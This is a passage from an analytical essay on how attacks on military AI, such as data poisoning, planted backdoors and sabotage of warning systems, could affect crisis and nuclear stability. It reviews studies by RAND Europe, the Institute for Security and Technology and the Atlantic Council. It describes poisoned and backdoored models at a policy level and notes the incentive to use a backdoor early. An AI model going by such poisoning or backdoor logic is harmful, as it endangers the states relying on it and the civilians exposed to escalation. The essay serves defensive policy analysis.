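The most direct treatment of these questions is RAND Europe's study of attacks on military AI, which used five scenarios. Britain's foreign ministry commissioned the study, and RAND published it on 29 September 2026. The summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, reports that even perceived vulnerability could make British defence less credible to allies and adversaries, and that these attacks may shift the advantage towards the offence. Sabotage is hard to distinguish from malfunction, which could cause miscalculation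 and mistrust. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, an attack on the conventional side could accidentally hit the nuclear side.

The scenarios illustrate how these things might happen, but not how often. Although RAND's peer review could check the study's reasoning, it couldn't supply missing cases. The finding on perceived vulnerability is especially important because it applies even without an attack. A rival could announce that it had poisoned a model, and the model's owner would struggle to disprove the claim.

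Other work describes how corrupted information might lead to a nuclear crisis. In Saltini's account, surveillance systems that use AI could feed false information into nuclear decision-making and lead leaders to believe that an attack is coming. Sabotage could also cripple a country's conventional forces so badly that it considers a limited nuclear strike to restore deterrence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024) used interviews, panels and a table-top exercise to study AI in nuclear command systems. Participants worried, among other things, that poisoned data could paralyse decision-makers or cause unintended escalation. These sequences are plausible, but each requires several safeguards to fail together, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is.

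The Atlantic Council study is more reassuring about nuclear weapons. Participants in its off-the-record workshop considered a hypothetical attack by many AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked NATO's possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They thought it politically unacceptable for NATO to set off a nuclear weapon for its electromagnetic pulse. The study concludes that escalation depends on targets, damage and casualties, whether or not a weapon uses AI.

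That conclusion is sensible for drones, which do visible damage, but less useful for a poisoned model, because the victim may not know what the damage is, who caused it or whether more is coming. The ranking is also based on what experts said about a fictional attack, without the pressure of a real crisis. The Atlantic Council itself expects AI to leave more room for error and misperception, so its findings don't really contradict RAND's.

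Undermining an enemy's confidence in its software could make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on how reliable that software was. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns of serious consequences when people trust a missile-warning algorithm too much despite its having too little training data. It also describes "trust gaps", in which a system works better than people believe, and treats accurate expectations as the goal. Sabotage that made a government distrust bad warning software might therefore prevent a false alarm. But if the government came to distrust good software, it might fear that it could not detect an attack and prepare to strike early.

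A planted backdoor may stop working whenever the enemy replaces the model, so the state that planted it has a reason to use it early in a crisis. An enemy that finds the backdoor first may take it as preparation for an imminent attack, even if an agency planted it years earlier and forgot about it.

RAND recommends agreeing with adversaries on communication channels and red lines, reviewing serious incidents, and preparing fallback systems. Fallback systems look most valuable because a unit can switch to them before anyone knows the cause of a failure. Commanders can stop relying on a suspect model within minutes, while investigators keep copies of its weights and inputs, and political leaders can wait for the findings. Red lines are harder to use because threatening to punish sabotage does little if nobody can show who was responsible.

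Simple checks before acting would help whether false information comes from an AI mistake or an attack. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources warned that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets. A rule that someone must read the original evidence before aircraft take off could catch claims a chatbot made up and some planted falsehoods.
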